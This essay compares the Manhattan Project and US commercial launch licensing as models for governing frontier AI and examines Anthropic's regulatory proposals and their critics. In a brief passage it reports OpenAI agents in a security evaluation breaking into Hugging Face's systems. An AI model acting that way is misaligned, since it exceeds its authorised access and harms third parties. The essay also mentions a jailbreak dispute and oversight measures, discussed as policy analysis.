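# Commercial Spaceflight and the Manhattan Project as Models for Governing AI

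## Two ways a state can handle a powerful technology

From 1942 to 1946, the US Army directed the Manhattan Project, the American government's wartime programme to build the first atomic bombs. Commercial spaceflight is the business of carrying satellites, cargo and people into space, which private companies in the United States do under government licence. Governments now face a choice between these two approaches with artificial intelligence (AI). They can build the technology themselves, or they can leave that to firms while licensing them, buying from them and sharing the risk of accidents.

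Several leading AI companies say they are trying to build advanced AI, meaning systems that match or exceed people at most mental work. Some people think the state should take charge of that effort, and they usually call this "a Manhattan Project for AI." Others think the government should treat AI companies roughly as it treats rocket companies. The history behind both proposals is more complicated than these comparisons suggest.

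### Four roles

A government can take four roles towards a technology. As a *developer*, it sets the goal, directs the work, pays for it and keeps the result. As a *customer*, it tells suppliers what it needs and pays them for it, while they decide how to make it and can usually sell it to others. As a *regulator*, it decides whether others may go ahead and on what terms. As an *insurer*, it promises to pay part of the bill for an accident, generally the part too large or too unlikely for private insurers to cover.

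One government can hold all four at once, and in American spaceflight different offices hold them. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025), a briefing for Congress, describes this division. NASA (the National Aeronautics and Space Administration), the civilian space agency, develops some of its own spacecraft but is also a customer, hiring companies to supply the International Space Station and to put scientific instruments in orbit. The Department of Defense is the other big customer, mostly for military and intelligence satellites.

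The regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the part of the Department of Transportation that also oversees airliners. Its Office of Commercial Space Transportation issues launch licences. It assesses the danger to the public and leaves the company responsible for whether the rocket works. The FAA does not license launches that NASA or the military carry out themselves (FAA, 2026); the agency running such a launch is responsible for its safety. The insurer's role dates from 1988, when Congress arranged for launch companies and the government to share the cost of claims by third parties.

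Congress also told the Department of Transportation to "encourage, facilitate, and promote" the industry it regulates, so the department is not quite neutral.

None of the four roles depends on who does the physical work. Private contractors do most of that work in American spaceflight, and they did most of it for the atomic bomb.

### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project grew out of a fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Physicists had discovered in late 1938 that uranium atoms can split when neutrons strike them, releasing energy and more neutrons, and by 1942 American and British scientists thought a bomb was feasible. That year the Army Corps of Engineers took over the work and put one of its officers, Leslie Groves, in command. Britain and Canada also took part. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer ran the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where scientists designed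 the weapons. On 16 July 1945 the project's scientists set off the first nuclear explosion, in the New Mexico desert, and in August American aircraft dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

Wikipedia's *Manhattan Project* puts the project's cost at nearly $2 billion, or about $27 billion in 2023 dollars. Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bomb, took only about $74 million of that, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. More than 80 percent went to building factories and producing the fissile material.

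Producing that material was the main difficulty. The useful form of uranium, uranium-235, makes up less than 1 percent of the natural metal and reacts chemically almost exactly like the rest, so engineers had to sort atoms by a weight difference of little more than 1 percent. The alternative was plutonium, which reactors can make from ordinary uranium and chemists can then extract. In 1942 nobody knew which method would work on an industrial scale, and the project ended up paying for four. The costs below are Brookings' figures.

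| Plant | How it worked | Cost to the end of 1945 | In 1996 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-25, Oak Ridge | Pumps pushed uranium gas through porous barriers, which lighter molecules passed slightly faster | $512 million | $5.8 billion |
| Y-12, Oak Ridge | Magnets bent beams of uranium, and lighter atoms curved more sharply | $478 million | $5.5 billion |
| S-50, Oak Ridge | A liquid uranium compound lay between a hot and a cold wall, and lighter molecules drifted to the hot side | $16 million | $0.2 billion |
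| Hanford | Reactors turned ordinary uranium into plutonium | $390 million | $4.5 billion |

All four contributed in the end. The three plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, came to work largely in sequence, each passing richer uranium to the next, and their output went into the Hiroshima bomb. Hanford, in Washington State, made the plutonium for the desert test and the Nagasaki bomb. Brookings divides the project's whole cost by the four devices it produced, one of which was never used. The result is about $5 billion each in 1996 dollars, which few companies could have justified to their shareholders.

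The workforce grew as fast as the plants did. Within about two years of the Army's takeover, the project employed some 125,000 people at once. So many workers quit Oak Ridge and Hanford that contractors had to hire more than 600,000 people in all by the end of 1946. The construction camp at Hanford housed 50,000 people at its peak, according to the Department of Energy. The National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* puts the populations of the permanent towns at about 75,000 in Oak Ridge by 1945, 15,000 in Richland, beside Hanford, and 6,000 in Los Alamos.

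Most of these people worked for companies. The chemical firm DuPont designed, built and ran Hanford. It asked for reimbursement of its costs, a fee of one dollar and protection against claims. A subsidiary of Eastman Kodak operated Y-12, a subsidiary of Union Carbide operated K-25, and the University of California managed Los Alamos. The Army also hired firms to build and run the towns.

But the firms had no say over the goal and no product of their own to sell at the end. The government was the developer and the only customer, it indemnified its contractors, and no outside body licensed its reactors. After the war, Congress kept the field under government control through the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which took over from the Army at the start of 1947.

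### How American launch became a market

American rocketry started from a similar position. Between 1963 and 1982, according to the FAA's *Origins of the Commercial Space Industry*, manufacturers built single-use rockets only under contract to NASA or the Department of Defense. A company that wanted a communications satellite in orbit had to go through NASA, which bought a Titan, Atlas, Delta or Scout rocket from its maker and had a contractor launch it.

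The government then set out to narrow the choice further by having the Space Shuttle, a reusable crewed vehicle that first flew in 1981, carry nearly everything, including commercial and foreign satellites. In July 1982 President Reagan issued a directive that made private investment in space a goal of national policy and also named the Shuttle as the country's main launch system, although these two aims conflicted.

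The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Continuing U.S. Leadership in Commercial Space at Home and Abroad* (2024) records a 2023 hearing at which the committee's chairman dated the private launch industry's real beginning to 1982, when a company made the first privately funded launch from American soil, though the rocket did not go into orbit. The Reagan administration soon offered the older expendable rockets to private firms. Its stated reasons were largely financial. Companies would take over the cost of production, and the government would gain a backup for the Shuttle at "essentially no cost", according to a White House statement reproduced by The American Presidency Project.

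In 1984 Reagan gave the Department of Transportation the job of fostering the new commercial launch industry, and Congress passed the Commercial Space Launch Act, which put the department in charge of licensing it. The licensing office moved into the FAA in the 1990s. Today the law requires a licence for anyone launching from the United States and for any American citizen or company launching from abroad.

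The Transportation Department at first thought its main task was to cut red tape. Two years later Secretary Elizabeth Dole (1986), in *Commercial Space News Briefing*, conceded that excessive regulation had not been the greatest barrier to commercial launches. The Shuttle was a bigger one, because NASA sold space aboard it for less than the flights cost, and the companies trying to sell the older rockets could not match the price. General Dynamics, which made the Atlas, and Martin Marietta, which made the Titan, found no commercial customers and went back to government work, and production lines closed.

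On 28 January 1986 the Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people aboard. NASA grounded the fleet for more than two and a half years, and with so few other rockets available, military, scientific and commercial satellites waited on the ground. That August Reagan announced that NASA would "no longer be in the business of launching private satellites" (Reagan Library, 1986). The Los Angeles Times' *Reagan Orders Shuttle, Limits NASA Mission* noted that this formally ended the original plan for the Shuttle to cover its costs by carrying commercial cargo.

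The 1984 Act did not create a market by itself. The first licensed launch came in 1989, five years after the Act and three years after the government stopped competing for customers. Progress was slow even then. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Worldwide Commercial Space Launches* lists 15 commercial launches worldwide in both 1990 and 1994, and the number of American launches fell from nine to five.

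Government purchases then did much to help the industry grow. In 1998 Congress told federal agencies to buy launches from American companies when suitable ones were available. After the Shuttle retired in 2011, the United States spent nearly a decade in the embarrassing position of relying entirely on Russian spacecraft to take its astronauts to the space station. That ended in 2020, when SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, flew a crew there under a NASA contract that paid for agreed results.

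Licensed launches have increased steeply since then. The FAA reports that it took 32 years to reach 500 licensed launches and re-entries, and only four more to add another 500. In the 2025 fiscal year six companies made 195 licensed launches, 161 of them by SpaceX. Those totals include short flights that never reach orbit. *Satellite statistics*, on the astronomer Jonathan McDowell's site Jonathan's Space Pages, lists 329 state and commercial orbital launch attempts worldwide in calendar 2025. The United States made 181 of them, or 55 percent. The OECD's *Governments remain central to fostering competitiveness and innovation in the space economy* (2026) gives the same American share and puts China at 28 percent. BryceTech's *Orbital Launches 2025* has a slightly higher American figure, 193 of 325, because it includes the American company Rocket Lab's flights from New Zealand.

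Analysts disagree about why SpaceX came out so far ahead. Phenomenal World's *Orbital Enclosure* (2026), an essay published a month after the company went public, estimates that SpaceX carried out about 82 percent of the world's commercial launches in 2025 and blames its lead on a long American push to deregulate space. Deregulation can be only part of the explanation, because the licensing law had been open to all companies for decades before SpaceX pulled ahead. The essay itself also gives considerable weight to the surge of investment after the 2008 financial crisis.

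Governments are still involved in commercial spaceflight. Government customers around the world supplied 53 percent of the launch industry's revenue in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service, and launches of US government satellites alone brought in 22 percent. The main change after 1986 was that the US government stopped selling launches and became a buyer, licenser and partial insurer, though NASA continued to develop vehicles for its own missions.

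### How frontier AI is made now

No government agency has ever run frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the few firms that train them) as NASA once ran launch. Private companies decide what to build and when, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States and several firms in China. To train a model, engineers feed enormous amounts of text and other data through a neural network and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers until its output improves. This takes huge numbers of specialised chips running together for weeks or months. The firms buy or rent the chips with money from investors, parent companies and paying users. More than a billion people now use AI, and American government agencies are among the many customers. No office in Washington licenses the training of a model as the FAA licenses a launch, and Congress has not agreed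 to share the cost of an AI accident.

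## Licensing launches by the danger to bystanders

A launch licence covers only the danger to the public, so a rocket can fail expensively and still have met the legal standard. On 15 November 2026 a Vulcan rocket failed about ten minutes into its flight and lost 40 Amazon satellites, as The Vanguard USA's *FAA Clears Environmental Review for Dream Chaser Landings* (2026) reported. The licence protects people on the ground, at sea and in passing aircraft. It does not cover people aboard, because of a moratorium that Congress has kept in force since 2004.

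The rules are in Part 450 of the federal aerospace regulations. Older rules often specified the exact methods companies had to use. When the FAA (2019) proposed Part 450, it wanted "performance-based" rules, which set a level of safety and let each company decide how to reach it.

### From application to licence

The FAA carries out four reviews before it issues a licence. For the policy review, it consults the Departments of Defense and State, NASA and other agencies about whether the launch would harm national security or foreign policy, or breach the country's treaty obligations. For the payload review, it assesses the cargo in much the same way and also considers whether it could endanger the public. Other agencies still license communications and Earth-imaging satellites.

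The environmental review comes mostly from the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), a 1969 law that requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of what they approve. In October 2026 the FAA finished this review for Dream Chaser, a small winged cargo spacecraft that Sierra Space plans to land in Florida. It found that sonic booms at the backup site in California would be about as loud as a thunderclap, and that the landings would not significantly harm the environment. The agency noted that passing the review did not guarantee a licence.

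The safety review is the main technical part of the process. The company must have a mission director, who gives the final approval to fly, and a safety official, who has direct access to the director and may examine every part of the operation. The director must address all of the safety official's concerns. The company then submits a flight safety analysis, for which the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) lists nine studies. Engineers work out the rocket's normal path and where it could stray if something breaks. They estimate how likely it is to fail at each point in the flight, what debris would fall, who would be underneath, and how far a blast wave or toxic cloud could reach.

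By law, the FAA must decide within 180 days of accepting an application. The company needs insurance against claims from the public before it can fly.

### The limits, with a worked example

Most of the safety review depends on a few numbers. The main one is a limit on expected casualties, the average number of people an operation would seriously hurt or kill if a company repeated it many times. The figures below come from *Safety Requirements* (2026) in the eCFR, the government's online text of the rules in force.

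| Who or what is at risk | Limit for each launch |
|---|---|
| The public as a whole | 1 in 10,000 expected casualties |
| Any one member of the public | 1 in a million chance of becoming a casualty |
| Workers at neighbouring launch sites, together | 2 in 10,000 expected casualties |
| Any one of those workers | 1 in 100,000 chance of becoming a casualty |
| An aircraft | 1 in a million chance that dangerous debris hits it |
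| Equipment critical to the national interest | 1 in 1,000 chance of disabling it, or 1 in 10,000 for a critical payload |

Suppose a rocket climbs out over the sea and then, for 20 seconds, crosses an inhabited strip of coast. Its engineers put the chance of a break-up during those 20 seconds at 1 in 1,000. The wreckage would scatter over 1,000 square kilometres where 50,000 people live, or 50 people per square kilometre. Each fragment endangers a small patch of ground around where it lands, and the patches total 500 square metres, or 0.0005 square kilometres.

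If the rocket broke up there, it would hurt 50 × 0.0005 = 0.025 people on average. Multiplying by the 1 in 1,000 chance of a break-up gives 0.000025 expected casualties, or 1 in 40,000. That uses a quarter of the allowance, leaving three quarters for the rest of the flight. Each resident's chance of harm is about 1 in 2 billion, far below the individual limit. That limit matters more for people living close to the launch pad.

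A brand-new rocket might have a 1 in 100 chance of breaking up on the same stretch. The result would be 0.00025, two and a half times the limit, and the company would have to move the flight path away from the coast or find a better launch site.

The limit applies to each launch separately, so total risk grows with traffic. If every one of the 195 licensed launches in the 2025 fiscal year had used its full allowance, the public could have expected one casualty about every 51 years. The Transportation Department now expects 10,000 licensed launches and re-entries a year by 2035, according to The Vanguard USA's *FAA proposes five rules to ease Part 450 launch licensing* (2026). At that rate the same allowance would permit one casualty a year. (That forecast may be far too high. In July the FAA itself projected only 507 operations for 2036, in its announcement *LIFTOFF* (2026).)

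### Aborts and accidents

The FAA also makes a company assume that its rocket has failed and estimate the casualties that would follow, a figure known as conditional expected casualties. If that figure exceeds 0.001 over areas the company doesn't control, the company must be able to abort the flight or show enough demonstrated reliability to satisfy the FAA. In the example the figure was 0.025, so the company would have to meet this requirement even if failure were very unlikely. Above 0.01, an abort system must meet the strictest design standard.

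Aborting usually means shutting down the engines or blowing the rocket apart. Before launch, the operator draws limits around the safe flight path, allowing for bad data and for the seconds that pass between a violation and the system's response. If live tracking shows the rocket crossing a limit, the system has to end the flight. An abort drops wreckage on whatever lies below, so the operator must place the limits where ending the flight doesn't increase the total risk to the public.

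After a mishap, the operator must notify the FAA within 24 hours, then investigate the root causes and report them. It must also put preventive measures in place before its next flight unless the FAA agrees otherwise. Failing to complete a launch as planned counts as a mishap. But the FAA can let flights resume during an investigation if the failure didn't threaten the public. For example, in July 2024 it let SpaceX's Falcon 9 fly again about two weeks after a leak in its upper stage left a batch of satellites in too low an orbit.

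After a successful flight, the operator must also compare the flight data with the assumptions in its safety analysis and resolve any inconsistency before that vehicle flies again.

### How the regulator has coped

Part 450 took effect in March 2021 and ran alongside the old rules for five years. By March 2026, when it became the only route to a licence, the FAA (2026) had issued 14 licences under it. The count is low compared with nearly 200 launches a year, partly because one licence can cover many launches, several versions of a rocket and more than one site.

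The agency's licensing work has shifted from issuing new licences to modifying existing ones. The Vanguard USA reported that the agency received 17 new applications and 179 requests for modifications over five years. Six changes to a single licence took 10,747 hours of staff time in one year. That is about 1,790 hours per change, close to a full working year for one person. Thirteen changes to another licence took 6,846 hours. Companies complained that the rule meant to streamline licensing had made it more cumbersome.

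In August 2025, President Trump ordered the Transportation Department to reconsider Part 450, and his administration wants capacity for 1,000 launches and re-entries a year by 2030. Several proposals followed in 2026.

| Measure | What it does | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Waiver of 13 laws (30 July) | Would excuse launch licences, launch sites and experimental permits from laws that are mostly environmental | Proposed; 30-day comment period over |
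| Five rules (5 October) | Would cut repeated paperwork and simplify some hazard analyses | Proposed; comments closed 4 November |
| Three rules (9 November) | Would change how operators show protection against accidents with several casualties | Proposed; comments close 9 December |
| Technical corrections (9 November) | Fixes six errors and inconsistencies | In force |

The July proposal is the most drastic. It covers NEPA, the Endangered Species Act, the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act, among others. *Cleared for Launch* (Inman, Stimers and Perry, 2026) explains that the Transportation Secretary may waive a legal requirement after consulting the agencies concerned, if the requirement isn't needed to protect public safety, property, national security or foreign policy. The FAA planned to consult those agencies while the proposal was already out for comment. California's attorney general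 and four state agencies filed formal comments.

On 1 December, Congress sent the President a bill that sets deadlines for agencies' environmental reviews in general and limits lawsuits over them, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026).

None of these measures would raise the 1 in 10,000 limit. The autumn proposals mostly change how a company proves that it complies. One would let an operator switch its abort system off for one phase of flight and back on for a later one. Another addresses a disagreement over the current wording. Some applicants thought it called for two casualty calculations and others for one, and FAA guidance hadn't settled the matter, according to Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026). Even a numerical rule in a field with decades of experience can leave engineers disagreeing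 about how to apply it. The law firm Wiley, in *Cleared For Takeoff* (2026), expects a larger overhaul in 2027.

### Amodei's comparison with aircraft

The FAA also certifies aircraft, judging whether each design is safe for the people who use it. It checks an airliner's structure, engines and controls against detailed standards, then approves the factory and each finished aircraft. Under its guidance, the chance of a failure that would destroy the plane should be no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. No rocket could meet that standard. Once an airliner is certified, airlines can fly it on any number of routes without a new risk calculation for the people beneath each one. If a flaw emerges, the FAA can ground the whole fleet, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months after two crashes killed 346 people.

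Certification works best when engineers already know how a type of machine fails. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the FAA has to decide case by case how to judge designs that have no written standards. Makers of new kinds of aircraft, such as electric air taxis, have complained that they can't tell which standards apply to their designs.

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for AI regulation modelled on the FAA's regulation of aircraft. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares frontier AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He wanted compulsory testing by qualified outsiders and a government power to block or reverse a model's release. Both would cover only biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other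 three dangers.

Anthropic (2026) published a framework for legislation alongside the essay. It would apply to developers whose models take more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Those firms would have to publish a safety framework and a report on their risks every six months, describe the test results of significant new models, report serious incidents within 15 days, and regularly bring in an independent evaluator.

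Some of this does look like aircraft certification. Experts examine a product before the maker supplies it to huge numbers of people, and the government can pull it from service. Anthropic also suggests licensing the evaluators, similar to how the FAA authorises manufacturers' own employees to carry out certification work on its behalf.

In other ways the proposal is closer to a launch licence. All four risks fall mainly on outsiders, and no official would judge whether the model gives good answers, just as no official judges whether a satellite will reach its orbit. Rocket law has a size threshold too, since small amateur rockets need no licence. Each developer would also name a corporate officer accountable for its safety framework, a little like the rocket company's safety official.

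Anthropic's framework differs from both aviation and spaceflight regulation on the most important point, approval before release. An airliner can't carry passengers and a rocket can't launch until the FAA has approved it. Under the framework's enforcement options, a developer could release a model without waiting for approval, and the agency would step in if the firm had skipped its reports, used a poor evaluator, or deployed a model that the assessments found too dangerous. One suggested safeguard would stop the agency from acting on its own judgement of the risk, and another would make it go to court. Incident reporting is also weaker than in spaceflight, with 15 days to report and no automatic halt. Amodei's essay, published with the framework, sounds stricter than these provisions.

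By November, Amodei (2026) wanted more, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* set out five principles for legislation, all still proposals: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. According to the summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, and the government could block either step.

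Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI company with access like an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explained. Spaceflight has a precedent, because the law requires launch companies to let the government place observers at their launch sites and rocket factories.

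The speed limit would be a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to help build its successor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself as an experiment. The nearest equivalent in Part 450 is the post-flight review, which has no fixed length. A rocket stays on the ground until its operator has reconciled the data with the safety analysis. A fixed wait gives researchers time but doesn't require them to find anything out. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that 14 days is hopelessly short. Amodei's plan also includes safety thresholds that companies would have to meet before they advanced further, and those might require the findings that a fixed wait doesn't.

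### Where the launch licence transfers, and where it doesn't

The launch calculation in the worked example multiplied the chance of failure by the harm a failure would do. For AI, the chance of failure is mostly unknown. Rockets fail often enough to produce statistics, and for a rocket with fewer than two flights, the FAA has engineers look at how similar new rockets did. Developers release a few frontier models a year, each different from the last, and the worst harms on Anthropic's list have no track record from which to estimate a rate. Testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack is useful, but it doesn't give the probability that someone will use the model for one and succeed.

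The FAA's other test, which assumes failure and limits the consequences, looks more promising. A regulator could assume that a model's safeguards have failed and ask how much damage the model could do. It would still need to agree with developers on how much damage is acceptable. In June 2026, for example, the federal government objected to a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, in Anthropic's Fable 5. FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026) reported that Anthropic disputed how serious it was and argued that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments." The models went offline while the two sides began working on a common method for judging jailbreaks. Launch companies may also disagree with the FAA, but they know the numerical limit they have to meet.

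A launch also has an obvious beginning, and before it the rocket poses little danger to anyone outside the site. AI development has several points at which a licence might apply, some more suitable than others.

Training is the hardest stage to license. A company about to start a training run can describe its computers and its precautions, but it can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. A licence at this point would resemble permission to build a rocket, which the FAA doesn't require. The argument for requiring one anyway is that thieves can steal a trained model, and that a model may become dangerous before anybody has approved its use.

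Internal use is easier to judge, because a finished model can be tested. But it has no public moment of launch, and outsiders may not know it has begun. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei cited the episode as one reason he wanted a slowdown. A law that applied only from public release would have come too late for it. The definition of "deploy" in the U.S. House's *The Frontier Act* (2026), a July bill text, begins with making a model available to a third party. If legislators want to cover internal use, it needs its own provision, and Amodei's November principles would supply one.

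The aircraft comparison fits public release through a company's own servers well. The developer can watch how people use the model, change its safeguards and switch it off, which gives it something like an abort system. But the developer can't do the equivalent of clearing the sea beneath the flight path, because users and the people they might harm are everywhere.

A developer releases open weights by publishing the numbers that make up a model, so that anyone can download and run it. This is the closest AI comes to a launch, since it happens at one moment and nobody can undo it. Anthropic's proposed remedy of restricting a model after release would do least here, because the copies are already on other people's machines. Requiring a licence before publication would have some effect. But an American licence would cover only part of the supply, because Americans can also download foreign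 models, whereas foreign rockets seldom come down in the United States.

### Doubts about approval

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the Food and Drug Administration, and Carson Ezell examined this kind of proposal two years before Amodei made his. They focused on approval regulation, in which the maker must run experiments and the government's permission depends at least partly on the results. They doubted that it would suit frontier AI if legislators simply copied it.

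Their first doubt is about the product, because a regulator has to know what it is approving, and an AI model changes as its developer retrains it, adds tools or alters its safeguards. The harms are also deeply uncertain, because nobody can list all the possible outcomes, let alone give each a probability. Risks can spread from one system or user to others. Finally, one firm may train a model, another adapt it and a third sell it to the public.

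The FAA's experience supports the worry about a changing product. Most of the licensing requests it received in the past five years were for changes to existing licences, and some of those took thousands of hours. Frontier models change much more often than rockets do. Anthropic's answer is to require a new public account of a model only when its capabilities rise materially or its safeguards weaken materially. That would cut the paperwork, but somebody still has to decide which changes are material, and the developer will usually know about them first.

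Amodei concedes part of the argument about uncertainty. Even with Anthropic's own voluntary rules, he has found that a fixed list of requirements can leave out big risks while 95 percent of the compliance effort goes to things that turn out to matter very little. He thinks the dangers are now clear enough to regulate, and Anthropic's framework adds an annual review of which developers it covers. Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval either, but they recommend learning from lighter kinds of AI regulation first and improving the tests.

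Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, are more pessimistic. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough* (2026), they argue that regulating models one at a time will fail because nobody can yet reliably tell how dangerous a model might become. Companies could then carry on as before with official approval. This seems the strongest objection to relying too heavily on a launch-style licence. The FAA can trust a company's calculations because past flights show whether the methods work, and Part 450 requires the methods to agree with that evidence or err on the cautious side. AI evaluators have much less evidence to check their methods against.

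Evaluators are also in short supply. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a review of OpenAI's rival proposal, concluded that most of what such a regime would need has yet to be built. Under OpenAI's plan, the evaluator couldn't block a release. The Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills had failed by June 2026, while modest ones close to what companies already did became law. Federal review before release was voluntary in 2026, but a Senate bill would give the National Security Agency mandatory access to frontier models for at least 21 days, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*.

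### The charge of regulatory capture

Amodei's critics on the right think he wants regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the agency that is supposed to oversee it. The columnist at Hot Air, a conservative site, pointed out that Anthropic had just gone public at a value of about $1.5 trillion, and argued that its preferred auditors would come from a small movement with close financial and personal ties to the company. On this view, the proposals would hold back Anthropic's competitors and leave its friends in charge of the tests.

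Anthropic answers the part about competitors by noting that its thresholds exempt small firms. Cesar Fernandez, who handles its relations with state governments, told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a start-up reaching them. WIRED thought a handful of promising ones could, given the billions it now costs to compete. That would hurt competition, though fairly narrowly, and the rules would also bind Anthropic.

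The concern about auditors is harder to dismiss. The framework would bar evaluators with a financial interest in the developer, and it suggests paying them from a common fund and sometimes assigning them at random. These precautions are sensible, but few people know how to test frontier models, and many of them have worked with or for the companies that make them. Even after a century of aviation, the FAA relied on Boeing employees to certify Boeing's work, and congressional investigators partly blamed that reliance for the 737 MAX crashes.

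Other critics make almost the opposite complaint, that the proposals are too weak and that Anthropic doesn't fully mean them. Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI said the suggested waiting periods would still let progress accelerate dramatically. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), supported much of the plan but doubted that risk reports would constrain companies, since a company that wanted to game them probably could. He also noted that embedded evaluators hadn't received the full employee-like access the companies had promised, partly because of trade secrets.

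Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI said the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block dangerous models only when catastrophe was imminent. By contrast, Amodei wrote in his November essay that federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed and that obeying it shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. He promised to make passing his principles one of his top priorities. Bullock isn't persuaded, and suggests that somebody write the strong bill the essay describes so that Anthropic has to say publicly whether it supports it.

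## The moratorium on passenger-safety rules

Congress placed a moratorium on most FAA safety rules for people aboard private spacecraft to give a new industry room to experiment, and calls it a "learning period". Some opponents of AI regulation now want a similar moratorium on AI rules and cite the spaceflight law as a precedent.

### What Congress froze in 2004

In June 2004 SpaceShipOne, a small rocket plane built by Scaled Composites, made the first privately run crewed spaceflight. That December Congress passed the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act, which gave the Transportation Department, and through it the FAA, authority to regulate the design and operation of spacecraft for the safety of everyone aboard. The same act suspended most of that authority for eight years.

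*Assessing the Readiness for Human Commercial Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (Ligor, Miller and colleagues, 2023), a RAND Corporation study for the FAA, quotes the moratorium's wording. During the learning period, the FAA may restrict or ban a design feature or operating practice only if it has already killed or seriously injured someone aboard a licensed or permitted flight, or contributed to an unplanned event with a high risk of doing so. Each rule must describe the incident behind it. The FAA can therefore respond to an accident or a near miss, but not to a danger that engineers foresee. For example, it could ban a type of hatch seal that had failed and nearly suffocated a crew, but it couldn't require every spacecraft to carry pressure suits as a precaution.

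The law did not change the protections for bystanders, so a rocket carrying people must meet the same public-risk limits as one carrying satellites. The FAA also treats the crew as part of the system that keeps the public safe, which lets it set rules for their qualifications, medical checks and life support. Companies must train passengers to deal with smoke, fire, loss of cabin pressure and emergency exits. NASA sets its own standard for astronauts on commercial spacecraft, requiring that the estimated chance of losing the crew be no higher than 1 in 270.

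Passengers' main protection is informed consent. The company must tell them in writing about the risks of launch and re-entry, the vehicle's safety record, and the fact that the US government has not certified it. Passengers also waive claims against the company, its contractors and the government, which waive their own claims in return. None of this covers the time between launch and re-entry, because no agency, including the FAA, has authority over people's safety in orbit.

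### From eight years to twenty-three

Congress has repeatedly extended the moratorium. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025) gives the history, and SpaceNews reported the May 2024 extension.

| Law | End of the learning period |
|---|---|
| Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004 | 2012 |
| FAA Modernization and Reform Act of 2012 | 1 October 2015 |
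| Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015 | 1 October 2023 |
| Three stopgap laws, 2023–24 | 1 January, then 9 March, then 11 May 2024 |
| FAA reauthorisation, May 2024 | 1 January 2025 |
| Defence authorisation, December 2024 | 1 January 2028 |

Most of the laws that extended the moratorium dealt mainly with other matters. The Senate passed the May 2024 FAA reauthorisation by 88 votes to 4, for instance, but that bill set national aviation policy for five years.

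One House bill would have kept the moratorium until October 2031, and a Senate bill would have blocked passenger-safety rules until the FAA had met its deadlines on licence applications. Neither became law. In April 2026 Akin Gump's *Space Legislation Tracker* (2026) described no Senate bill that would extend the moratorium past 2028.

If Congress lets the moratorium end, the FAA may propose passenger-safety rules from 1 January 2028, but new protections would take longer. In 2023 the agency expected to need about five years from its first meeting with an industry committee to a final rule. The committee issued its findings in April 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations*. The FAA still has to draft rules, take comments and perhaps weigh costs against benefits, so binding rules look unlikely before 2030.

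### The SpaceShipTwo accident

Only one event has met the conditions of the accident exception. On 31 October 2014, SpaceShipTwo, which Scaled Composites was testing for Virgin Galactic, broke apart over the California desert. The co-pilot died and the pilot was badly hurt.

SpaceShipTwo slowed itself for re-entry by swinging its tail upwards, a movement called feathering. The crew were supposed to unlock the tail at 1.4 times the speed of sound. The co-pilot unlocked it at about 0.8, while the rocket motor was still pushing the craft through the speed of sound, and the air forced the tail up and tore the craft apart. The National Transportation Safety Board investigated and put the main blame on Scaled Composites for failing to guard against a single human error that could destroy the craft. It also criticised the FAA, which had waived a requirement to analyse the hazards of human error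 and had not made sure that the company was taking the precautions cited in the waiver.

That requirement belonged to the permit process, which exists to protect the public, so the moratorium did not stop the FAA from enforcing it. The accident is therefore weak evidence that the learning period leads to deaths. It is also weak evidence that the exception works, because the FAA could have written a rule afterwards and chose not to, and the Board had not asked for one. The Board sent the agency eight safety recommendations. By April 2023, Ligor and colleagues report, three were closed with an acceptable response, one was closed with an unfavourable response, and four were still open. The recommendations led to a new standards committee and changes to FAA procedures, but no passenger-safety regulation.

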